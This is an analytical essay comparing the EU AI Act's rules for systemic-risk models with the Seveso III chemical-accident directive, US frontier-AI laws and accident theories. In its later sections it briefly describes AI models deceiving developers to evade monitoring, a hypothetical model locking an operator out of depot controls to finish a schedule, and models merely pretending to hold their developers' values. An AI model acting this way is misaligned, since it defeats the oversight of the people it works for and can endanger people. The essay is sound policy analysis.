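Here C is the training computation, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of *tokens* (the short pieces of text it learns from). For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

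A model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25, operations to train, more than three times the threshold. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, is close to this size. A model trained on the same number of tokens would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N in the formula should then include only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need about 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is less than half the threshold, although the model is larger than the 405-billion-parameter one. The formula also covers only a single training run, but according to Recital 111 the total includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training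 data.

The threshold hasn't changed, though some summaries of the Act are out of date or give wrong numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the July 2026 amendments, contains no changes to Article 51 or to Article 52, which sets out the procedure. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers since 2 August 2026, so the classification now matters more.

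A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. If a company trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 16,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, training would take about 66 days and the total would pass 10^25 operations after 18 days. The company would have known this when it planned the run. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* cites as a reason for early notification that developers allocate computing resources in advance. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that under the Commission's guidelines the notice may be due before training ends.

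Along with its notice, the provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, adds that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A provider might show, for instance, that it trained its model inefficiently and that the model is far less capable than the leading ones. It probably couldn't rely on having few customers. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

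The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to take account of the criteria in Annex XIII, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training, or a substitute such as its cost or energy use;
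- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- test results, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- the number of business users, with a high impact on the market presumed from 10,000 registered users in the EU;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Annex gives no figure for end-users. Carey's article mentions one million, but that figure isn't in the amended text. Having 10,000 registered business users supports only a presumption about the model's impact on the market, and the Commission must still consider the other criteria. This count may also miss indirect use. If 1,000 hospitals use a model through one software firm, the provider may have only one registered business user.

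A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models classed as having systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### Five to fifteen companies, or hundreds of models

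The chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They thought the threshold may have been right when lawmakers passed the Act, because only a handful of models exceeded it then, but they cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. If that happens, the category will include many models that are far less advanced than the leading ones, and their developers will have duties written for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

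Carey put the number of models above the threshold at about 25 in 2025, all from private companies, and the number at the 10^24 level at 63 in December 2024. There seems to be no reliable count for 2026, but the number has very likely risen. Research that Carey cites found that the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. If a company that used 10^24 operations in December 2024 increased its training computation fourfold each year, it would cross the threshold in about August 2026. There are fewer providers than models, since one company may have several models above the threshold.

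The same growth in training computation makes the threshold a poorer guide to which models are the most advanced. If computation grows fourfold each year, the model that used the most in 2024 would have used only a sixteenth as much as the leader in 2026. Better training methods also make computation a less reliable measure of capability, because a newer model can do more with the same number of operations.

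The chairs suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, base it partly on capabilities, or set up a quick and reliable way for companies to contest their classification. The Commission can change the threshold through a *delegated act*, a measure it adopts under powers granted by a law, without asking Parliament and the member states to pass a new one. Article 51 requires it to change the threshold when the state of the art makes this necessary.

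Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that, according to an internal document, the Commission had put off several rules, including the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk. Delay has some advantages. A low threshold brings companies to the Commission's attention, and those with harmless models can contest the classification, whereas a high one could miss a dangerous model whose developer used computation efficiently. But each challenge takes up officials' time, and the chairs thought the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, already had too few staff.

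### A protein model at the boundary

The hospital's cheap model has great reach but lacks advanced capabilities. ESM3, a family of models that design proteins, might have a dangerous capability but may not count as general-purpose. Users give the model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in what is missing. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, for academic research. Two larger versions, with 7 and 98 billion parameters, are available only through the developer's online service, which has safety filters.

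In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared ESM3's abilities with seven steps needed to carry out a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. Their ratings are subjective and rest on the model's documentation, not on experiments. They also mention researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real risk, and they accept that an attacker would still face serious obstacles in getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection.

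Even if the danger is real, ESM3 probably falls outside the rules on systemic risk, because they cover only general-purpose models. ESM3 does many tasks, but all of them concern proteins, and the Act doesn't specify whether that is general enough. One recital supports a broad interpretation, under which models are general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision. The Commission's guidelines support a narrower one. Their indicative test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. They also give a model of physical systems as an example that doesn't qualify.

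This result is strange given that Annex XIII names biological sequences among the types of input and output the Commission should consider, and that Recital 110 mentions biological weapons. Because the guidelines aren't binding and allow case-by-case assessment, Qureshi and colleagues suggest the Commission could treat ESM3 as general-purpose and designate it, preferably while relaxing the language test. Lawmakers could also amend the Act to allow designation of models that aren't general-purpose, or add such models to the EU's export controls, although export controls wouldn't stop misuse inside the EU.

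The case for regulating the downloadable version is weaker than they suggest, because their figure for its training computation is almost certainly wrong. They give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the 1.4-billion-parameter version, with 771 billion tokens of data. By the formula above, one pass through that data takes only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, so reaching their figure would take about 165 passes. The 98-billion-parameter version would need fewer than three, so the figure very probably belongs to that version.

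The correction matters because Qureshi and colleagues worry most about the downloadable version, which anyone can run without the developer's safety filters. At 6.5 × 10^21 operations, that version would fail both the guidelines' computation test and their language test. Relaxing the language test might bring in the largest version, but it would do little to bring in the smallest unless the Commission also set aside the computation threshold. Computation is a poor measure of a model's danger when its training data concentrate on one potentially dangerous subject.

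### Three objections to the category

Carey thinks the category creates more uncertainty than it removes, and sets out three problems. The first is that uncertainty becomes a permanent part of the law. The Act measures capabilities against those of earlier models, so nobody can know in advance which future models will qualify, and any change to the threshold will come after the technology has moved on. The threshold also doesn't specify which risks a company should prevent. Carey compares this to EU rules on fishing nets, which protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned the practice because removing the largest fish left the stock genetically poorer, but by then the earlier theory had become law.

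The fishing nets can also support the opposite lesson, because lawmakers got into trouble by fixing a scientific theory in a rule, and a category they can revise is one way to avoid this. A precise list of dangerous abilities written in 2023 would probably have left out some that matter now. The Act also doesn't assume that models below the threshold are safe, as Carey argues it does. The threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which companies can contest for models above it, and the Commission can still designate models below it.

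Carey also objects that a model is either in the category or out of it. The Code softens this division, since scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. A provider can skip some steps, such as outside testing, for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment. But the category needs to be revised to keep working, and the threshold is still the one from 2024. Carey's criticism on this point has become stronger since the article appeared in August 2025.

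Carey also objects that lawmakers left much of the definition to the companies it is supposed to restrain. Providers helped draft the Code, and they carry out the assessments themselves. Carey expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure, such as cyberattacks, over harder questions about rights. As evidence, Carey cites the Code's third draft, which moved fundamental-rights risks to a list for "potential consideration".

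The final Code partly addresses this. Signatories now have to consider fundamental rights as one of five types of risk, but the four specified risks still cover them only where manipulation affects them. Companies can't drop those four, and independent experts rather than companies chaired the drafting. The Act's definitions override the Code's if the two conflict. A company that doesn't sign must still report how it intends to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's page for providers.

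Involving companies also makes practical sense because they know their models best, and in 2025 no regulator had enough experience to write detailed rules alone. This supports giving companies a role in finding risks, but is a weaker argument for letting them decide which risks count. Beyond the four specified risks, a signatory still has a good deal of freedom to conclude that a risk isn't systemic, and a company that profits from a model has an obvious reason to do so.

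The remaining objection is that the duties on systemic risk fall on the provider of a model, but a model causes harm only once someone builds it into a system. The hospital's letter program might fall outside the Act's strict rules for high-risk uses even though it runs on a model with systemic risk. In that case the software firm has no duty to look for systemic risks, although it knows more than the provider about what happens in the hospitals.

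The Code partly closes this gap from the provider's side. Signatories recognise that their assessments should cover the other software a model may be built into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model, as the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act shows. The office can therefore examine both ChatGPT and the model behind it. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure. The change also doesn't cover systems built on another company's model, unless they are part of a very large platform or search engine.

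AI agents make it harder to decide which models pose systemic risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes clear boundaries around a system, a fairly stable level of risk and well-defined roles for the people responsible. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. After improvements, the agent did much better in Anthropic's offices, but in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An assessment in the first office would have been a poor guide to how the agent behaved in the second, where different people were trying to get it to give them things.

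Carey accepts that extending the duties to everyone who builds on a model would also cause problems. Small firms might not be able to afford the work, and responsibility could be spread so widely that nobody had an overall view. The software firm could count how often doctors correct the letters in its 1,000 hospitals, but it wouldn't know that a bank, a court and a fuel depot depend on the same model.

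## What counts as a major accident in chemical safety law and in AI law

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III, defines a major accident as an occurrence such as a large emission, fire or explosion. It must result from "uncontrolled developments" while the site is operating, involve a dangerous substance, and lead to serious danger to human health or the environment. The danger can be immediate or delayed, and on or off the site. An accident can meet this definition without hurting anyone, as when a cloud of petrol vapour from a fuel depot drifts over a housing estate and disperses without igniting. A worker's fatal fall from a ladder at the same depot doesn't meet it, because no dangerous substance was involved.

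The AI Act uses the term "major accident" but does not define it or give numbers comparable to those that accompany the definition in chemical safety law.

### The numbers in Annex VI

EU countries must tell the Commission about major accidents that pass certain lines, so that others can learn from them. The lines are in Annex VI of the European Union's directive. Any one of these consequences is enough:

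- a death;
- a hospital stay of at least 24 hours for six people on the site, or for one person outside it;
- damage that makes a home outside the site unusable;
- evacuation or confinement for more than two hours, if the number of people multiplied by the hours is at least 500;
- loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone for more than two hours, if people multiplied by hours is at least 1,000;
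- property damage of at least €2 million on the site or €500,000 outside it;
- lasting damage to half a hectare of protected habitat, ten hectares of ordinary countryside or ten kilometres of river, with similar lines for lakes, coasts and groundwater;
- effects in another country.

Evacuating 200 people for three hours (600 person-hours) exceeds the threshold, but evacuating 100 people for four hours (400 person-hours) does not. The thresholds are lower for harm outside the site, presumably because neighbours never agreed to the risk and have no training for it.

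An accident can also qualify for notification based on the quantity of the substance alone, which is why some notified accidents injure nobody. Annex VI only sets out which major accidents a country must report and doesn't define "major accident". It also encourages countries to report smaller accidents and near misses that are technically interesting.

### From the first tonne to the emergency plan

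Seveso III applies to a site once the quantity of a dangerous substance there reaches the first of two thresholds. The site is then in the *lower tier*, and it moves to the *upper tier*, where the duties are heavier, if the quantity reaches the second. For petrol the thresholds are 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes, so a depot with 4,000 tonnes is in the lower tier. The thresholds can also depend on the form of the substance. Potassium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient, has two entries in the European Union's list, one with thresholds of 5,000 and 10,000 tonnes and the other with thresholds of 1,250 and 5,000 tonnes.

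A site with several substances can't stay outside the rules just by keeping each of them below its own threshold. For substances with similar dangers, the operator adds up the fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity on the site and Q is the threshold. A depot with 60% of the threshold for one flammable liquid and 50% for another has a total of 1.1, so the law covers it. The AI Act doesn't add models together in this way, so a company with five models just below the Act's computation threshold doesn't cross it, even if one hospital uses all five.

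Before building the depot, its operator must notify the authorities of the substances, their quantities and the surroundings. The operator must also write a *major-accident prevention policy*, which sets out its aims, its managers' responsibilities and its commitment to keep improving. It must review this policy at least every five years. The directive requires the operator to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and to be able to prove at any time that it has done so.

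If the depot grows past 25,000 tonnes, the operator must also give the authorities a *safety report* demonstrating that it has identified the possible accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures against them. For a new site, the authorities examine the report before the site starts operating and can forbid it from opening. The operator draws up an internal emergency plan for its own staff, and public authorities draw up an external one for the surrounding area. Both must test their plans at least every three years. Nearby residents, schools and hospitals receive instructions on what to do in an accident without having to ask for them.

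Some duties fall on governments alone. Planners must keep suitable distances between dangerous sites and homes, busy public places and, as far as possible, main roads and railways. This applies to new buildings near existing sites as well as to new sites, so planners must consider a depot when someone applies to build a school beside it.

*Domino effects* are accidents at one site that make an accident at another more likely or more harmful. Suppose a fertiliser warehouse stands 200 metres from the depot. Each operator knows its own site and may reasonably think its risk is small, but a fire at the depot could set off an explosion in the warehouse. The directive makes the authorities responsible for finding groups of sites like this because they receive notifications from both operators. The operators must then exchange information and take the combined hazard into account in their policies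 and plans.

### Twenty-two accidents a year, or fifteen

The European Commission's four-yearly review of the directive, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), gives an average of 22 major accidents a year for 2019 to 2022, compared with fewer than 30 a year for 2005 to 2022. The figure of 22 seems to include events that were not major accidents. The Commission's database had 87 published events for those four years, or just under 22 a year, but only 62 were major accidents. Another 24 were near misses, and one was classed as "other". Major accidents alone averaged 15.5 a year, or about one a year for every 710 of the 11,059 sites under the directive in 2022.

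Even 15.5 is probably too low, because countries typically publish a report six months to two years after an accident, and the database leaves out accidents still under investigation. It shows 24 major accidents for 2021 but only six for 2022, and a backlog is a more likely explanation than a real fall of that size in one year. The number of accidents is also a poor guide to the harm. The Commission's chart shows 15 deaths in 2022, the most of the four years, although that year has the fewest accidents. The chart shows 24 deaths in total, while the text gives 40, 39 of them on site.

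These figures show that major accidents are rare at the sites the directive covers. The Commission treats them as evidence that the directive helps to keep accidents rare, but they can't show how much it helps, because nobody knows how many accidents the same sites would have had without it. Comparing sites just above and just below a threshold would be a better test, but sites below it don't have to report. Four years is also too short a period to reveal much about disasters that happen once in fifty years.

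Practice also sometimes falls short of the legal duties. About 4% of upper-tier sites had neither an external emergency plan nor permission to do without one. In 2022, 21% of existing plans had not been tested for more than three years, which countries mostly blamed on the pandemic. Authorities do use their strongest power, which is to shut sites down. Nine countries reported shutting down a total of 67 sites because of seriously deficient safety measures.

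### An example in a recital, then an example in an appendix

Seveso III's definition of a major accident is a poor fit for Recital 110 of the AI Act, which mentions major accidents without defining them. The definition applies only for the purposes of the directive and requires a dangerous substance. The directive also excludes military sites, radiation hazards, pipelines and most transport of dangerous goods. Neither a collision between two passenger trains nor a meltdown at a nuclear power station is a major accident under Seveso III, yet both seem to be the kind of event the recital is about.

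The term "major accident" entered the drafts of the AI Act only in December 2023 and does not appear in any of its binding articles. The wording of the Code became a little firmer between drafts. The third draft listed further risks for "potential consideration", while the final version gives examples, including major accidents, that companies "will draw upon" when they compile their list of possible risks.

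Suppose a provider's model runs inside a program that controls valves at fuel depots. Under the European Commission's Code, the provider has to consider possible accidents at the depots and their causes, and then decide whether the risk is systemic. It could argue that overfilling a tank isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities, because a much weaker program could make the same mistake. The AI Office could reply that nobody would have let a weaker program control the valves overnight without supervision. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Code doesn't settle the question.

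If the company decides that the risk is systemic, it has almost the same duties as for the four specified risks. It must write scenarios, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The main difference is that it may use other criteria where risk tiers (measurable levels of capability or risk) don't suit the risk. If it decides that the risk isn't systemic, none of these duties apply. The company must still describe its identification process in its Model Report to the AI Office, but the Code doesn't expressly require a reason for each risk it left out.

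This problem only partly applies to chemical accidents, because one of the four specified risks includes them. However, the examples given for that risk concern weapons and related materials, so it would be hard to argue that it covers a petrol tank that overflowed because a program relied on a faulty gauge.

### How bad is bad enough?

The closest equivalent to a major accident in the AI Act's articles is the *serious incident*. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (act legal) sets out the provision that requires providers of models with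 systemic risk to report such incidents to the AI Office.

None of these thresholds is numerical. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 counts life-threatening illness, temporary as well as lasting bodily impairment, and conditions that require a hospital stay as serious harm to health. One hospitalised person could therefore be enough, much as one hospitalised neighbour of a chemical plant can be. But Freshfields points out that the draft covers only high-risk AI systems, not the separate duty on model providers.

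The AI Act's threshold for infrastructure disruption is much higher than Seveso's because the disruption must be "irreversible". An explosion that cuts off electricity to 400 people for three hours causes 1,200 person-hours of disruption, which passes the threshold in Seveso's Annex VI. Under the AI Act, a far larger power cut might not count if engineers can switch the power back on, unless it also kills someone or causes one of the other listed harms.

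California took a different approach. Its law on advanced models, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, centres on *catastrophic risk*, the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
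- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report *critical safety incidents*, which have lower thresholds. One injury is enough if it results from loss of control over a model or from theft or alteration of its weights (the numbers that make up the model). If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even without an injury, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

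New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Governments can use the OECD's 2024 definitions, which aren't law, when writing their own. These range from an *AI incident*, which covers any actual harm of the listed kinds, to a *serious AI incident* and then an *AI disaster*, which disrupts a community so badly that it may be unable to cope on its own.

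| Rule | Harm to people | Harm to property or nature | Further condition | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III, notice to the Commission | One death; six hospital stays on site or one outside; 500 person-hours of evacuation | €2 million on site or €500,000 outside; stated areas of land and water | Uncontrolled event with a dangerous substance | In force |
| AI Act, serious incident | One death or serious harm to health | "Serious", with no figure | An AI system's incident or malfunction led to the harm | In force for providers of models with systemic risk |
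| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property; nature not included | One incident, and one of three kinds of conduct | In force |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | One death or injury in some cases, none in others | No separate line | Stolen or altered weights, loss of control, deception, or harm from a catastrophic risk | In force |
| RAISE Act, both categories | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
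| OECD, AI incident | Any injury or harm to health | Any harm | An AI system's development, use or malfunction led to it | Not law |
| OECD, serious AI incident | One death or serious harm to health | "Serious", with no figure | As above | Not law |
| OECD, AI disaster | No figure | No figure | A serious incident that may exceed a community's ability to cope | Not law |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 and that the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In November, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that companies could already register under the act. Illinois has also passed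 a law on advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's main threshold is very high by the standards of chemical safety. Even if all 40 deaths in the Commission's four-year record had happened in one explosion, they wouldn't have passed it without some serious injuries as well. The two thresholds have different purposes, so the comparison is a little unfair. Annex VI selects accidents for governments to learn from, while "catastrophic risk" determines which risks companies must assess in advance, and a low threshold there could distract them from the worst dangers with hundreds of small ones. But an industry that only studies accidents with more than 50 victims will have very few to learn from. The categories with lower thresholds help, although they cover only a few kinds of accident. California's technology department must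 recommend each year whether to update the definition of a "frontier model", but the law doesn't require it to review the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

### Sixty deaths at the depot

In the hypothetical fuel depot accident described earlier, an AI program relied on a stuck gauge, a tank overflowed and sixty people died. We assume here that the depot holds 4,000 tonnes of petrol and that the model is advanced enough for all the AI laws to apply.

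Under Seveso III this is a major accident, and one death would have been enough to require notifying the Commission. The depot's operator must explain the circumstances, and the authorities must analyse the technical, organisational and managerial causes. They may well discover the program's part in the accident, but the directive does not require them to tell the company that made the model.

Overfilling the tank is very probably a serious incident under the AI Act as well, even if the gauge malfunctioned and the AI system didn't. The Act's definition covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, and the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, which seems to include overfilling a tank. Under the Code, it is enough that the model's involvement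 led to a death, even indirectly, so the question of what malfunctioned doesn't arise.

The provider must report the sixty deaths if it learns that its model was involved, but it might not have had to assess the risk beforehand, because only the duty to assess depends on the definition of systemic risk.

The accident exceeds California's threshold of 50 victims but probably still falls outside the state's law. The model didn't help with a weapon or launch a cyberattack. It also did nothing that would be murder if a human did it, because an operator who trusts a stuck gauge may be careless but usually isn't committing murder. The model stayed within its permissions, so it didn't evade anyone's control. For the same reason, the accident is hard to classify as a critical safety incident, unless a court interprets "loss of control" to include a program that nobody was watching. The result would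 be the same under the RAISE Act once it takes effect.

Under the OECD's definitions this is a serious AI incident, and perhaps an AI disaster if the town's hospitals and fire brigade can't cope.

If the model had instead locked the night operator out of the controls to finish its delivery schedule, the lockout would count as evading the control of a user, and the same sixty deaths would meet California's definition of a catastrophe. The state laws mainly cover misuse and disobedience, neither of which is involved in most of the accidents that Seveso III is meant to prevent.

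The laws differ even more when nobody is hurt. Suppose instead that a passer-by smells petrol, someone closes the valve by hand, and 300 people spend four hours in a sports hall before going home unharmed. The evacuation adds up to 1,200 person-hours, so under Seveso III the country has to notify the Commission. Under the Code, the event is only a near miss unless it seriously harms the ground or water. The provider has to consider a near miss if it casts doubt on the Model Report, but doesn't have to file an incident report. California wouldn't require a report either. The OECD would probably call the event an "AI hazard", meaning an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, whereas in Seveso III the hazard is the petrol itself.

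### Seveso III and the EU's AI rules, duty by duty

The table compares Seveso III with the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk and with the Code. It compares only the texts. A gap doesn't mean that lawmakers considered a duty and rejected it, and nothing in the Act suggests that they worked from the chemical rules.

| Duty in Seveso III | Nearest duty for AI models | Match |
|---|---|---|
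| Two tiers, based on the quantity of dangerous substances on a site | One category, based mainly on training computation | Partial |
| Notify the authorities before building or operating | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition | Close |
| Take all necessary measures, and prove it on request | Proceed only if the systemic risks are acceptable, and keep records to show it | Close |
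| Prevention policy and safety management system, reviewed every five years | Safety and Security Framework, assessed at least every 12 months | Close |
| Safety report, which the authorities examine before a site opens | Model Report, which the AI Office receives by the time of release but needn't approve | Partial |
| Review safety documents before a significant change | Update the Model Report before releasing a significant change | Close |
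| Internal emergency plan, tested every three years | Assign responsibility for responding to serious incidents | Partial |
| External emergency plan by public authorities | – | **None** |
| Safe distances through land-use planning | – | **None** |
| Authorities identify groups of sites with domino effects | – | **None** |
| Tell people who may be affected what to do | Publish summaries of safety documents where necessary | Partial |
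| Consult the public on new sites and nearby buildings | – | **None** |
| Report major accidents; authorities analyse the causes | Report serious incidents; the provider analyses the causes | Partial |
| Routine inspections, normally every year or every three years | Powers to investigate, but no routine schedule | Partial |
| Authorities must shut down seriously deficient sites | The Commission may restrict a model or have it withdrawn | Partial |

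The duties in Seveso III and AI law that match most closely are those a company can carry out inside its own organisation, such as writing a policy or reviewing a change. The Seveso III duties with no counterpart in AI law concern the area outside the site, and they fall mostly on public authorities, which know where the houses and other plants are.

In some respects the AI rules are stricter. A company normally has to update the Model Report for its most capable model every six months, while a depot's safety report can stand for five years if nothing important changes. The Code also includes access for outside evaluators and detailed protection against theft of the model. These differences make sense because a petrol tank changes little from year to year and, unlike a model, can't be stolen by copying files.

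Some of the missing duties would make no sense if copied literally. A model has no location, so planners can't keep it 500 metres from a school. That distance is meant to limit how many people an accident can reach, and the nearest equivalent for a model would be a limit on what it may connect to, such as the depot's valves.

To apply the domino rule, authorities need a list of sites and a map. For AI models, the equivalent list would show which hospitals, banks and depots rely on which model. Neither the Act's rules for models nor the Code requires anyone to compile it.

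External emergency plans would need the least adaptation. Other EU laws already require many hospitals and banks to prepare for failures at their suppliers, but each institution plans for itself. If the model behind the letter-writing programs in 1,000 hospitals had to be switched off overnight, someone would have to warn all the hospitals, decide which to help first and find staff to write letters by hand the next day. The authorities around an upper-tier chemical site normally have to plan for such problems in advance and rehearse the plan every three years.

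## Theories of why major accidents happen and how well they fit AI

Safety researchers have argued since the late 1970s about whether some accidents will happen despite every effort to prevent them. The answer affects practical decisions about AI. For example, adding a second model to check the first may make a product safer according to one theory of accidents and more dangerous according to another.

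### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

On 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel was still hot. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), backup pumps started, but a closed valve blocked their water, and a maintenance tag hid the lights that would have shown this. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened, then stuck open. A control panel light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument suggested that there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

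Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, argued that faults that would not be serious alone are bound to combine dangerously in systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part soon changes others, leaving little time to step in. Engineers can't design out every dangerous combination because they can't foresee them all, and each new safety device adds more of them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

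AI agents seem to have both properties. The underlying models are hard to understand, and agents can act faster than people can follow. Perrow's theory predicts that groups of agents will cause accidents even if each agent usually works well, and that adding agents to check the others will create new kinds of failure. Some evidence from everyday tasks supports this. According to *From Spark to Fire* (2026), experiments have found that chaining agents together often makes them only slightly more reliable, while introducing breakdowns that a single agent wouldn't have.

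Drawing on work by Maas, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests applying the theory by keeping AI out of important functions or limiting its speed and autonomy. Perrow advised against building a system at all if an accident would be catastrophic. Dividing the work among many independent programs is not an easy solution, because decentralisation loosens coupling but adds complexity, as *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out.

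Perrow's theory explains the operators' confusion at Three Mile Island better than it predicts which industries are dangerous. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) notes that Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled. Yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash, while mining, which Perrow rated much lower, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that his ratings might partly reflect a rough idea of how often each industry had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

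### Challenger and the gaps in layered defences

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in its booster rockets, so that the second could hold if the first leaked, but the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had warned that freezing weather might make the rings fail, but managers overruled them.

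The psychologist James Reason compared defences against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes made on the day, while others, such as a poor joint design, may have been there for years. In the *Challenger* accident, the two rings and the engineers' warning were three slices, and the holes were connected. The same cold affected both rings, and Leveson and colleagues add that the second ring made managers overconfident about launching.

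For AI, the model implies that many different safeguards can make up for one another's weaknesses, so adding more should help. But extra safeguards add little if they share a cause of failure, as the depot's gauge and switch did when one technician maintained both.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven methods of making models safe with seven conditions that could defeat them. The three methods that are cheapest to use train a model on feedback from people, other models or weaker supervisors. The same five conditions could defeat all three, including that a model may only pretend to have the values its developer wants. Two other methods, having models debate each other in front of a judge and changing how a model represents ideas internally, might together withstand six of the seven conditions if developers can combine them. These are judgements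 based on published research, and nobody has measured how often the methods fail together.

Some experiments support layering safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed dangerous material from a model's training data, then added training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests. The combination resisted several kinds of attack better than filtering the data alone, but the added training helped only slightly, if at all, against attempts to retrain the model.

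### Columbia and high-reliability organisations

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with few disasters, which is hard to explain if accidents are inevitable. In the 1980s, researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts began studying such groups, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. *Organizing for Reliability* describes them as groups that could not rely on trial and error, because their first error could be their last. Later work credited them with five habits: they look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to whoever has the relevant experience, regardless of rank.

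NASA lacked several of these habits in 2003. Foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank during launches for two decades, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. A high-reliability organisation would have treated it as a warning. When a piece hit *Columbia*'s wing, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers turned them down. The shuttle broke up during re-entry, and its seven astronauts died.

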